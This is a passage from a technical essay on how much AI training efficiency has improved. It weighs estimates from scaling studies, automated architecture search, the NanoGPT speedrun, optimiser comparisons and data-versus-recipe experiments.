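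*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how much scale-dependence could matter. In this case, ability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only while *A* is below *T*, so if compute stops growing, they can't raise ability above *T*². Real gains depend less on scale, since normalisation and better optimisers helped even the smallest networks. But past progress came while compute budgets were growing, so it probably overstates what the same research would have achieved on a fixed stock of chips.

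### How much is left without the two big changes?

Byrnes's own estimate covers only the core learning method and excludes the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another 2× for newer tricks. Multiplied together, these give just under 10× from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. The estimate also leaves out better data, faster code for particular chips and methods for handling longer texts, which Byrnes counts separately. Byrnes describes it as the view of someone with no experience of training language models.

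One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations. The commenter listed about fifteen others from recent Chinese models and said that Muon, a newer optimiser, had alone improved efficiency by about 2×. Hans Gundlach replied that the later innovations matter, but that the paper only covers innovations up to 2023. Byrnes then raised the estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

The same exchange shows how hard it is to attribute a gain even when everyone agrees it exists. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a large algorithmic gain, although nothing in Gopher's published description explained it. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data included about twenty times as much text from books as theirs.

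Byrnes also checked the accounting against *nanochat*, which matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. That factor could plausibly be split into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from faster code and 8× from better data. Byrnes chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that the accounting is possible. Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computation each year gives the hardware figure some support. Excluding hardware leaves about 100× for code and data over seven years, or 1.9× a year. That is slower than most of the survey's estimates, but still enough to cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $1 million over that period.

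### A company's view

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed at a much higher rate of "maybe ~4x/year", in a passage that Byrnes quotes. A 2020 paper from Amodei's team had put the rate at about 1.68× a year. Both figures are for the total effect of "compute multipliers", which are changes that give the same result for less money. Amodei says frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×.

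A gain of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes cannot reconcile even 3,000× with the known changes to transformers and suspects double counting. Suppose, for example, that a company's chips run at 60 per cent of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers that to 40 per cent. Engineers then rewrite the code and bring it back to 60. The company could reasonably call this a 1.5× improvement in software. But anyone who also counts the new chips as running at 60 per cent has counted the same computation twice.

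Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Amodei was guessing at the current rate, and one commenter pointed out that this does not imply 4× in every earlier year. According to the passage, the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency, so the newer guess may include them. A company's internal list of multipliers also contains methods that outsiders have never seen. Still, a bare figure of 4× a year cannot be used to measure training code alone.

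### Gains that hold at every scale

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models would keep improving if developers could get no more compute. They were thinking of export controls on chips, but the same question applies to an AI system trying to improve itself on a fixed number of chips. They divided methods into those that help only at large scale and those that help at any scale, and tested both kinds on networks with about 50 million and 110 million weights. The tests covered layer normalisation, rotary position encoding, FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention), and two ways of simplifying attention, sparse attention and multi-query attention.

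| Change | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention barely changes the number of training steps, but it shortened the larger network's training from 484 minutes to 320. The simplified forms of attention made the smaller network worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one.

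Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue without more compute. Their results show real gains on small networks, but the combined gain from the methods that supposedly work at any scale fell by about half when the network roughly doubled in size. Two sizes and a fixed number of training steps are too little to show a trend, so the gain may level off at 1.8×, or it may keep shrinking. In these tests, the combined gain was nearly the product of the three separate gains, unlike in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so how much the gains overlap seems to depend on which changes a researcher combines.

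Both groups found that the largest gains came from methods that work best at scale. They differ mainly on future progress, which Gundlach and colleagues think may depend on entirely new architectures, while Sanderson and colleagues see room for more improvements that work at any scale.

### The jump in 2026

These estimates mostly describe progress up to 2025, and models have improved unusually fast since then. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

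Better training methods may explain part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. But according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use much more compute. If so, the jump came from the end of a delay, and the underlying research may not have sped up. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but a loss curve alone cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

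One extra training run could show a company how much of its efficiency gain depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that rumoured gains of 10× a year come from comparing each new model with the previous year's scaling curve. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3×. Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company would use its 2026 methods to train a model on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The two gains are fairly close because budgets grow only a few-fold in a year, whereas the comparison with LSTMs includes more than a decade of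 growth.

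## Can automated search find much better architectures?

People designed the transformer by hand, and it saved more training compute than any other change in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting. Neural architecture search automates this kind of design work. Researchers have worked on it for about a decade, first with fairly simple algorithms and more recently with language models that write the code for each new design.

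### How a search works

A search needs a set of possible designs, a way to propose the next one, a test of its quality that takes little compute, and a rule for choosing the winner. *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, searched for a better order for the parts of a transformer. An ordinary transformer alternates between attention steps and steps that process each token separately, but *Composer* allowed any sequence of the two. A network with 32 steps then has 2³² possible forms, or more than 4 billion, so a program can test only a tiny fraction.

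The program proposes designs by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the scores of untested designs, and tries those whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. To score a design, it trains a small version on synthetic puzzles about manipulating tokens. At the end, it takes a group of the best designs and, at each position, uses the step that most of them have there, because the single top scorer may have been lucky. It then repeats or stretches this pattern to build a network up to about 1,000 times larger.

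The resulting networks have about twice as many processing steps as attention steps. At sizes from 350 million to 8 billion weights, their loss is about 0.03 lower than that of Llama 3.2, an ordinary transformer from Meta, and their test accuracy is about 2 per cent higher. They also train 1.25 times as fast. A fall of 0.03 at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4× on the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. This conversion is rough because the two groups trained on different text.

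The hard part was finding a small, quick test that predicts how well a design will work at full size. Acun and colleagues first shrank both the network and its training data, to 4 million weights and about 100 million tokens of web text. The design that won that search barely beat Llama 3.2 when scaled up, and its lead shrank with longer training. Larger test networks produced better designs, but the search took more than 25 GPU-days. The puzzles worked about as well with less than an eighth of the GPU time.

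### What the early searches cost

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. The controller's reward was the accuracy of each network it described, so it gradually wrote more descriptions like the successful ones. To find an image classifier, they trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips for about four weeks.

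Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs. It copies a good one, changes the copy at random, trains it, and removes an old or weak design to make room. A well-known search of this kind, run by Google, used 450 chips for about a week.

Weight sharing takes far less computation. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, and each candidate uses that network's weights instead of training its own. ENAS, a weight-sharing method from 2018, needed less than 16 hours on a single chip. But because the same weights have to work for many candidates, the program can rank the candidates in the wrong order.

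None of this showed that choosing designs cleverly helped much. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared ENAS with a program that drew designs at random, trained each one briefly and dropped the worst. The random program did at least as well on both benchmarks, one for text and one for images. Random choice combined with weight sharing gave the best result that any architecture search had achieved on the text benchmark.

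If random designs do this well, most designs in the space must already be good. Much of the credit belongs to the people who defined the space, because they filled it with parts they knew to be useful. Their choices also limited what a search could find. Zoph and Le ran a second search in 2016, for language, and found a recurrent cell that beat the LSTM's. But every candidate was a recurrent cell with a running memory like the LSTM's, so the search could never have found the transformer, which has no such cell.

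### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

In 2019, David So and others at Google ran an evolutionary search that started from the transformer. The resulting architecture, the Evolved Transformer, matched the translation quality of the larger version of the original transformer with about 38 per cent fewer weights. This is a useful saving, but the new architecture is still recognisably a transformer.

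Two years later, So and others searched a less restricted space, using a program that built networks from basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made blocks. They reported that the resulting design, Primer, needed about a quarter of the training compute of an older transformer at 500 million weights.

According to *Primer* (2021), most of the gain came from two small changes. The first squares the output of ReLU, the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second adds a small convolution to attention, which mixes each token's numbers with those of its nearest neighbours. Once the search had found these changes, a person could add either one to a transformer in a few lines of code.

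### Why the gains shrink

A reported gain can depend on the code used to measure it. Sharan Narang and others tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase, on a model of about 220 million weights, and found that many didn't improve performance (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). People designed most of these changes, so the problem isn't specific to automated search.

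Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer variants, using networks with 1.2 billion weights. They also trained the unmodified network three times from different random starts to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six variants scored better than chance variation would suggest, six scored worse, and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements passed a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons. The larger one raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The other came from a variant whose training broke down at 3 billion weights from all three random starts.

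Primer's squared activation, one of the variants tested, gained about 0.5 points but didn't pass the stricter test. This may be partly because the comparison network already had a better activation than the older transformers. Zhao and colleagues also didn't tune the settings for each variant, so some that failed might do better with tuning.

A search on small networks can also reject the architecture that would be best at larger scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change with model size. Suppose a new design has 5 per cent more reducible loss than the old one in a small test, so a search that keeps only the best small networks would drop it. If its reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.100), and the old design's falls as C^(−0.093), the new design catches up only after compute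 has grown about 1,000-fold. After a million-fold increase, roughly that from a 10¹⁹ FLOP experiment to a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, it gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7×.

Luck also inflates the winner's score. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same network's average accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points when it was retrained. If a program tried 1,773 equally good designs with that much random variation, the best would appear to beat the average by about 0.7 points. Retesting the winner removes this bias, and the gain often shrinks in larger tests for that reason alone.

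### Language models as designers

The number 1,773 comes from ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose designs, write the code, fix errors and analyse the results. The paper presenting it first appeared in July 2025 as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" and is now called *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). ASI-Arch mainly used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are far behind current models.

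They applied it to linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. They started from DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture that uses its memory to predict each new item and then uses the error to correct the memory.

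ASI-Arch trained 1,773 networks of about 20 million weights each. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on a score that combined loss, test accuracy and a language model's rating of the design. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01 per cent over 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet.

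This gain of 0.97 points is only slightly larger than the 0.92-point spread among three human designs. Mamba2 scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet, while Gated DeltaNet, which its inventors presented as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it. Xu and colleagues point out that the new gain is nearly three times Mamba2's, but Mamba2's gain was small. The five new designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search, but only 0.29 on the other tests.

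The five designs also train 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and use 42 to 99 per cent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every network on the same amount of text. Given as much chip time as the new designs, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text, which might have closed the gap. Better low-level code could make the new designs faster, but nobody has shown by how much.

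The original paper also reported a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs grew linearly with the number of experiments. Linear growth is expected if a constant share of attempts passes a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show that the best design keeps getting better. There is somewhat better evidence that the system learned something general. Xu and colleagues turned its most successful ideas into rules and applied them to three other families of networks, which gained 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

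*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) prints the same table of architecture results, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. It gives the length of the largest training runs as 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

### A fairer test with a stronger model

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal compute by giving each network the same number of training FLOPs, so a design that used more compute per token trained on less text. It also rejected any design whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. The 16 agents all ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. They kept private notes and shared their results. A scheduling rule gave more turns to agents with recent successes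 but still gave some to the others.

The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent relative of DeltaNet. One agent added a second memory, a single list of numbers that contributes the same context to every prediction. Other agents refined how this second memory was corrected. One of them then tried correcting the original memory first, which improved text prediction but worsened results on other tests. Another agent corrected the second memory first, which produced the winning design, Context-First DeltaNet.

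The team trained 63 networks of about 150 million weights each to reach this result. By the usual estimate, that took about as much computation as training the single 1.3-billion-weight network that followed. In the table, perplexity is derived from loss, and lower is better. Retrieval means finding a fact planted in a long text.

| Test | Baseline, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Baseline, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
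|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense accuracy | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Retrieval accuracy | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

The new design still beat the baseline at the larger size, but two of its three gains shrank. Retrieval is the clearest example. Accuracy rose from 29 to 50 per cent in the quick test that guided the search, but by only 4 points in the full test and 0.4 points at 1.3 billion weights.

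The larger gain in common-sense accuracy is partly due to a weak baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. It scored best of the three human designs at 150 million weights but worst at 1.3 billion, a small example of the ranking changes that Tay and colleagues describe. At the larger size, the new design beat the best human design by 0.6 points, compared with 1.9 points over Gated DeltaNet-2.

How the agents worked together seems to have mattered. Without the profiles, the search stopped improving after 22 of its 80 rounds, and its best design scored about half as high on the combined measure. Liu and colleagues report only one run of each version, so chance may explain some of the difference.

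### Do agents leave the known designs?

A language model can write any network, whereas older searches were confined to a fixed set of options. But Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that language models' proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from the training data. In ASI-Arch, a language model classified the origin of each idea. It attributed about half to published papers and only 10 per cent to the system's own invention. Among the 105 best designs, the share of original ideas was lower, at 6.6 per cent.

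This may be sensible, since most original ideas fail, but it suggests that agents soon use up the easy combinations. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that a language model's proposals improve a network quickly at first, but the gains then level off. A conventional search that starts from that point improves the network further, because the search can systematically test how several choices work together.

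*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents both on arranging existing parts and on inventing new ones. Eleven agents spent up to 24 hours arranging existing parts in very small networks. When scaled up to 1 billion weights, two of the resulting designs beat Llama 3.2, a conventional human design, by 2.4 and 3.8 per cent on standard tests. The better one combines transformer parts with Mamba, an existing alternative to attention. Other agents had to write new attention mechanisms for long texts, and on two tests their best results came within 2.3 and 2.6 per cent of the human record.

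People still get gains at least this large by combining known components. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an open language model that replaces some of a transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The model matches the final performance of Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer, with 19 to 58 per cent fewer training tokens, depending on the test, which is a saving of 1.2× to 2.4×.

### From published designs to frontier models

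There seems to be no public report of a frontier model that uses a design from ASI-Arch or the later agent searches. This is weak evidence against these designs, because the leading companies rarely publish their architectures and the most careful of these searches is only two months old. Some practical models do use results from older searches. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models and *nanochat* both use Primer's squared activation. Acun and colleagues also note that the Nemotron family uses a form of architecture search that removes or replaces blocks in trained networks.

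All of these cases improve an existing kind of network, and the searches with the most detailed results had little freedom to do anything else. ASI-Arch had to start from DeltaNet, and the agents in the study by Liu and colleagues could change the memory but not the network's depth, its width or the step that processes each token separately. Their modest gains are good evidence of how much one family of designs can still be improved, at least for networks of about a billion weights, but we can't infer much from them about whether a better family exists.

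Small experiments might still reveal a much better family of architectures. Even in networks of a few million weights, the transformer's lead over the LSTM was far larger than the differences these searches measure. A search program in 2016 would probably have detected this lead if it had tried a transformer. The difficult step was proposing a language model without recurrence, and nobody has yet published a case of an AI system proposing a comparably large change.

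## How much do changes to the training pipeline and the data add?

A developer who keeps the transformer can still change the training pipeline, the code that controls how the network learns and what it learns from. The pipeline starts with a large collection of text, mostly web pages. Filters remove spam, duplicates and garbled pages, and other code sets the mix and order of the rest. An initialisation routine sets the network's random starting weights. The network then trains on batches of text, often hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and a learning-rate schedule usually makes the optimiser's steps smaller towards the end of the run. When the run uses many chips, other code divides the work between them and combines their results after each batch.

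These choices depend on each other. For example, a larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which way to move each weight, so the steps can be larger, but the network takes fewer of them for the same amount of text. To find out whether changing one setting helped, researchers may have to retune several others.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of pipeline improvements comes from a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. The researcher Keller Jordan based it on code that Karpathy published in 2024, which trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Entrants change the architecture and the training code to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text faster than the previous record, on the same kind of machine. The main contest fixes the training text and limits the network to about 124 million weights per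 token, so better data or a bigger network can't account for the gains.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records, and the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6×. Some large gains took little insight. For example, one record gained 30 per cent mostly by switching to a newly released library for attention.

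Most later records saved a per cent or two. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025, including these:

| Part of the code | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Attention heads that work in pairs | 3.1% |
| Batch size | Batches that change size during the run | 2.0% |
| Learning-rate schedule | Higher minimum rate, with a schedule for text length | 1.3% |
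| Initialisation | Tuned starting values in attention | 1.2% |
| Data order | Batches that start at document boundaries, with a longer final slowdown | 1.1% |
| Optimiser | A variant of the existing optimiser | 0.6% |
| Division of work | Chips exchange results while they compute | 0.4% |

It takes about 70 savings of 1 per cent to halve the time, and finding even one can be slow. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that three students at Yale ran dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that saved 0.6 seconds. The record leaves out such failures, so it understates the effort involved. Progress was also uneven. The time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by 20 per cent in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes.

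A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. Two analyses that METR cites, by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill, put the yearly gain in FLOP efficiency at only 1.6× to 1.7×. They measure from 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, and 31× over seven years is 1.63× a year. The slower rate is the better guide to research in general, because the contest's early entrants applied several years of published work at once.

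Nearly all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic. The number of training tokens fell by almost the same factor as the training time. Karpathy's version trained on just under 10 billion tokens, while the three-minute record needed only 0.73 billion, according to Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*, a copy of the contest's documentation.

### How much of this carries over?

Some of the tricks would be useless outside the contest. One entrant adjusted a setting to match the lengths of documents in the contest's dataset. Another made the network rule out impossible continuations only while the program measured its final loss.

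Other tricks may help only networks of about this size. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier experiments imply a gain of 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, while the contest's average rate would give 6.77× over the same years. Gundlach suspects that part of the difference comes from tricks that don't work on larger models or that fit the contest too closely. The earlier experiments may also have missed some real improvements.

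Many of the changes also help in somewhat larger networks. A second contest, for a network with about 350 million weights, shows similar gains. Karpathy also said that many of the improvements in the larger *nanochat* came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison (2026)). These networks are still much smaller than the largest models, and METR warns that what matters at 124 million weights may differ a lot from what matters above 100 billion.

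In 2026, an entry that combined many changes cut the record from 67.6 seconds to 39.9. In October, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. This sixfold speedup was larger than that of all the other records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg's idea was to use the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to go through 37 billion tokens of training text and build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence. At each position, the program looks up the most common continuations and gives them to the network as hints, and the network learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from sources such as *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduce the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19, but most of the benefit comes from more ordinary phrases.

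After nearly a hundred records, one idea could still make training six times as fast. But the comparison with earlier entries is not quite fair, because the table draws on far more text than the network trains on. A network that reaches the target loss partly by looking up phrases has probably learned less than one that reaches it without doing so. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned many common phrases and quotations, so the hints would probably help it less.

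### Utilisation and its ceiling

Code can also make training faster without reducing the arithmetic. The time for a run is

time = FLOPs / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the program achieves. It stays below 100 per cent because chips wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and because some operations can't use the fastest circuits. Better code keeps the chips busy, for example by sending the results for one layer while the chip computes the next.

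The chip's peak speed limits this kind of gain. A run at 40 per cent utilisation can become at most 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). Raising utilisation to 60 per cent would make it 1.5 times as fast, leaving a further speedup of at most 1.67 times. By a rough calculation, *nanochat*'s two-hour run performs about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip. That is about 35 per cent of an H100's peak for 8-bit arithmetic, so perfect code could make the run just under three times as fast. Arithmetic with fewer bits can raise the peak, but the peak is fixed for any given chip and number format.

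Gundlach estimates that everything except the reduction in FLOPs contributed only about 1.1× in the speedrun between 2024 and 2026. The estimate is rough because Gundlach used AI models to work out the FLOPs from the records. The estimate also starts from code that Karpathy had already optimised well, with FlashAttention and other fast routines.

Estimates that start in 2019 allow for a larger gain from faster execution, but they disagree about its size. METR quotes a total speed-up on fixed hardware of 707× from Whitfill and a cost reduction of about 75× from Gundlach. Both find a similar saving in FLOPs, roughly 30× over the period. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much faster the same arithmetic now runs, about 2× on Gundlach's figures and about 20× on Whitfill's. A gain of 20× would be possible only if the 2019 code used very little of the chips' speed or if part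 of the gain came from lower-precision number formats.

### What a better optimiser adds

Optimisers are a good test of how far published gains can be trusted, because researchers have proposed many new ones and some researchers have compared them carefully. An optimiser updates each weight using its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The simplest optimiser, SGD, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each weight.

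AdamW, the standard choice for years, adjusts the step for each weight separately:

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, and η is the learning rate. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, *m* is small compared with √v and the weight barely moves. If the gradient is small but keeps the same sign, the weight moves about as far as one with a large gradient. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

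Muon, which Jordan and others developed in the speedrun, uses the fact that most weights belong to matrices. It averages the gradients for a whole matrix and looks at the result as a set of directions, each with a size called a singular value. A few directions usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes all the sizes roughly equal, so that weaker directions also get a full step. It does this by repeated matrix multiplication. In the simplest version of the method, each round replaces the matrix X with

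1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

which turns a singular value *s* into 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a tuned version of this formula that needs only a few rounds.

Papers often claim that a new optimiser trains networks 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives on networks with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For every optimiser, including AdamW, they adjusted one setting at a time until no further change helped. For the largest network, they instead predicted the best settings from those of the smaller networks.

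Much of the claimed advantage came from poor tuning of AdamW. Many papers used AdamW settings copied from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made it up to twice as fast on a network with 100 million weights. A new optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore appear up to twice as fast if its inventors tuned only their own. Using identical settings for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings differ between optimisers. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

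Wen and colleagues found that, with fair tuning, no alternative to AdamW was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best were Muon and other optimisers that work on whole matrices, and their advantage fell from about 1.4× on the smallest networks to 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights. They measured speed in tokens rather than time, and each step of a matrix-based optimiser takes up to 10 per cent longer, which could cancel much of a 1.1× gain. Optimisers that treat each weight separately, including Lion, which came from an automated search in 2023, did little better than AdamW.

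The study also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse several times during a run, especially as the learning rate fell. An automated search that saves compute by stopping weak candidates early may therefore stop the one that would have finished best.

Careful studies disagree about which optimiser is best. Another comparison from 2025 ranked two modified versions of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues think its much smaller batches explain most of the difference. In their own tests, Muon also lost its lead when they trained networks on eight times the usual amount of text. The best optimiser seems to depend on how much text and how many chips a developer has.

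The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both far larger than any network in the study, chose to use Muon. This suggests that its advantage is still worth having at that scale, although it doesn't show how large the advantage is. The measured 1.1× is hard to reconcile with the 2× that a commenter credited to Muon in the exchange with Byrnes.

Recent refinements to Muon have produced even smaller gains. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) compares four versions, each tuned separately. The new version reached a loss of 3.1945 on a copy of the smallest GPT-2, compared with 3.1980 for ordinary Muon. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, that difference corresponds to about 3 per cent of the compute. The loss varied by only about 0.0005 between repeated runs, so the improvement is probably real.

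Results are similar in a branch of the speedrun where entrants improve only the optimiser. The scores in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* imply that people have cut the number of training steps from about 3,290 to about 2,600, a gain of 1.27×.

Other changes to the training loop may help more than a better optimiser. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method in which the network first reads tokens in groups, so that it gets through more text with the same amount of computation, and later reads them one at a time. On a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion weights, the method reached a lower loss than ordinary training in 40 per cent of the time, a gain of 2.5×. If the gain holds up against a baseline tuned as thoroughly as Wen and colleagues tuned theirs, it will be well above that of any optimiser they tested.

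### Better recipes or better data?

All these comparisons keep the training text fixed, but Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress since about 2022 is progress in data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tests. Millidge compares this training to coaching a child for a particular exam.

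Millidge proposed settling the matter by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han published such an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe, which includes the architecture, optimiser and training settings, and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained networks on different pairings of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because a network's loss isn't comparable across different collections of text.

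| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The data gain is more than three times the recipe gain. Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for both changes together (last row) compounds to only about 15×. They call the gains mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. However, two improvements can add up in test scores and still save much less compute together than their separate savings suggest.

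The results also depend on the choice of tests. Training on the Pile, a 2020 collection, gave much worse results than training on the older and smaller OpenWebText. The Pile includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with general questions in everyday English. Part of the 12× may therefore come from the newer text's resemblance to the tests. Programming tests, for example, would probably favour different data.

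The recipe figure is uncertain too. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, and the optimiser comparisons show that incomplete tuning can hide a 2× gain or make one appear where there is none. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than *nanochat*'s, so they could not detect recipe gains that appear only at large scale.

They also expect strict filtering to matter less for large models. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. If a filter leaves too little text, the large network has to read the same pages many times, and it learns less from this than from new pages of lower quality. At the scale of the leading models, the data gain could therefore be smaller and the recipe gain larger than in these experiments.

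Gundlach has a different reason to doubt the gains from data. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on roughly 100 billion tokens by repeating a much smaller dataset about ten times. Karpathy's copy matched it on a test of common sense after fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text, without repetition. The apparent gain from data is 3× to 4×, and the same comparison for the smallest GPT-2 gives about 10×. OpenAI could have got much of that gain by collecting more text of the same quality and balancing text and network size better. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone contributed 2× to 4×. Gundlach finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests, such as difficult mathematics, where ordinary web text contains little that helps.

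Gundlach and colleagues' accounting measures how well a network predicts a fixed body of text, so it can't show how much new data helped models with mathematics or programming. Some people have tried to settle the argument with it because most of the gain it measured came from architecture and scaling, but one of its co-authors rejected this use in a discussion of Millidge's essay. The co-author thought many separate changes had produced many separate abilities, which are hard to add up in one unit.

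### Does better data count as better code?

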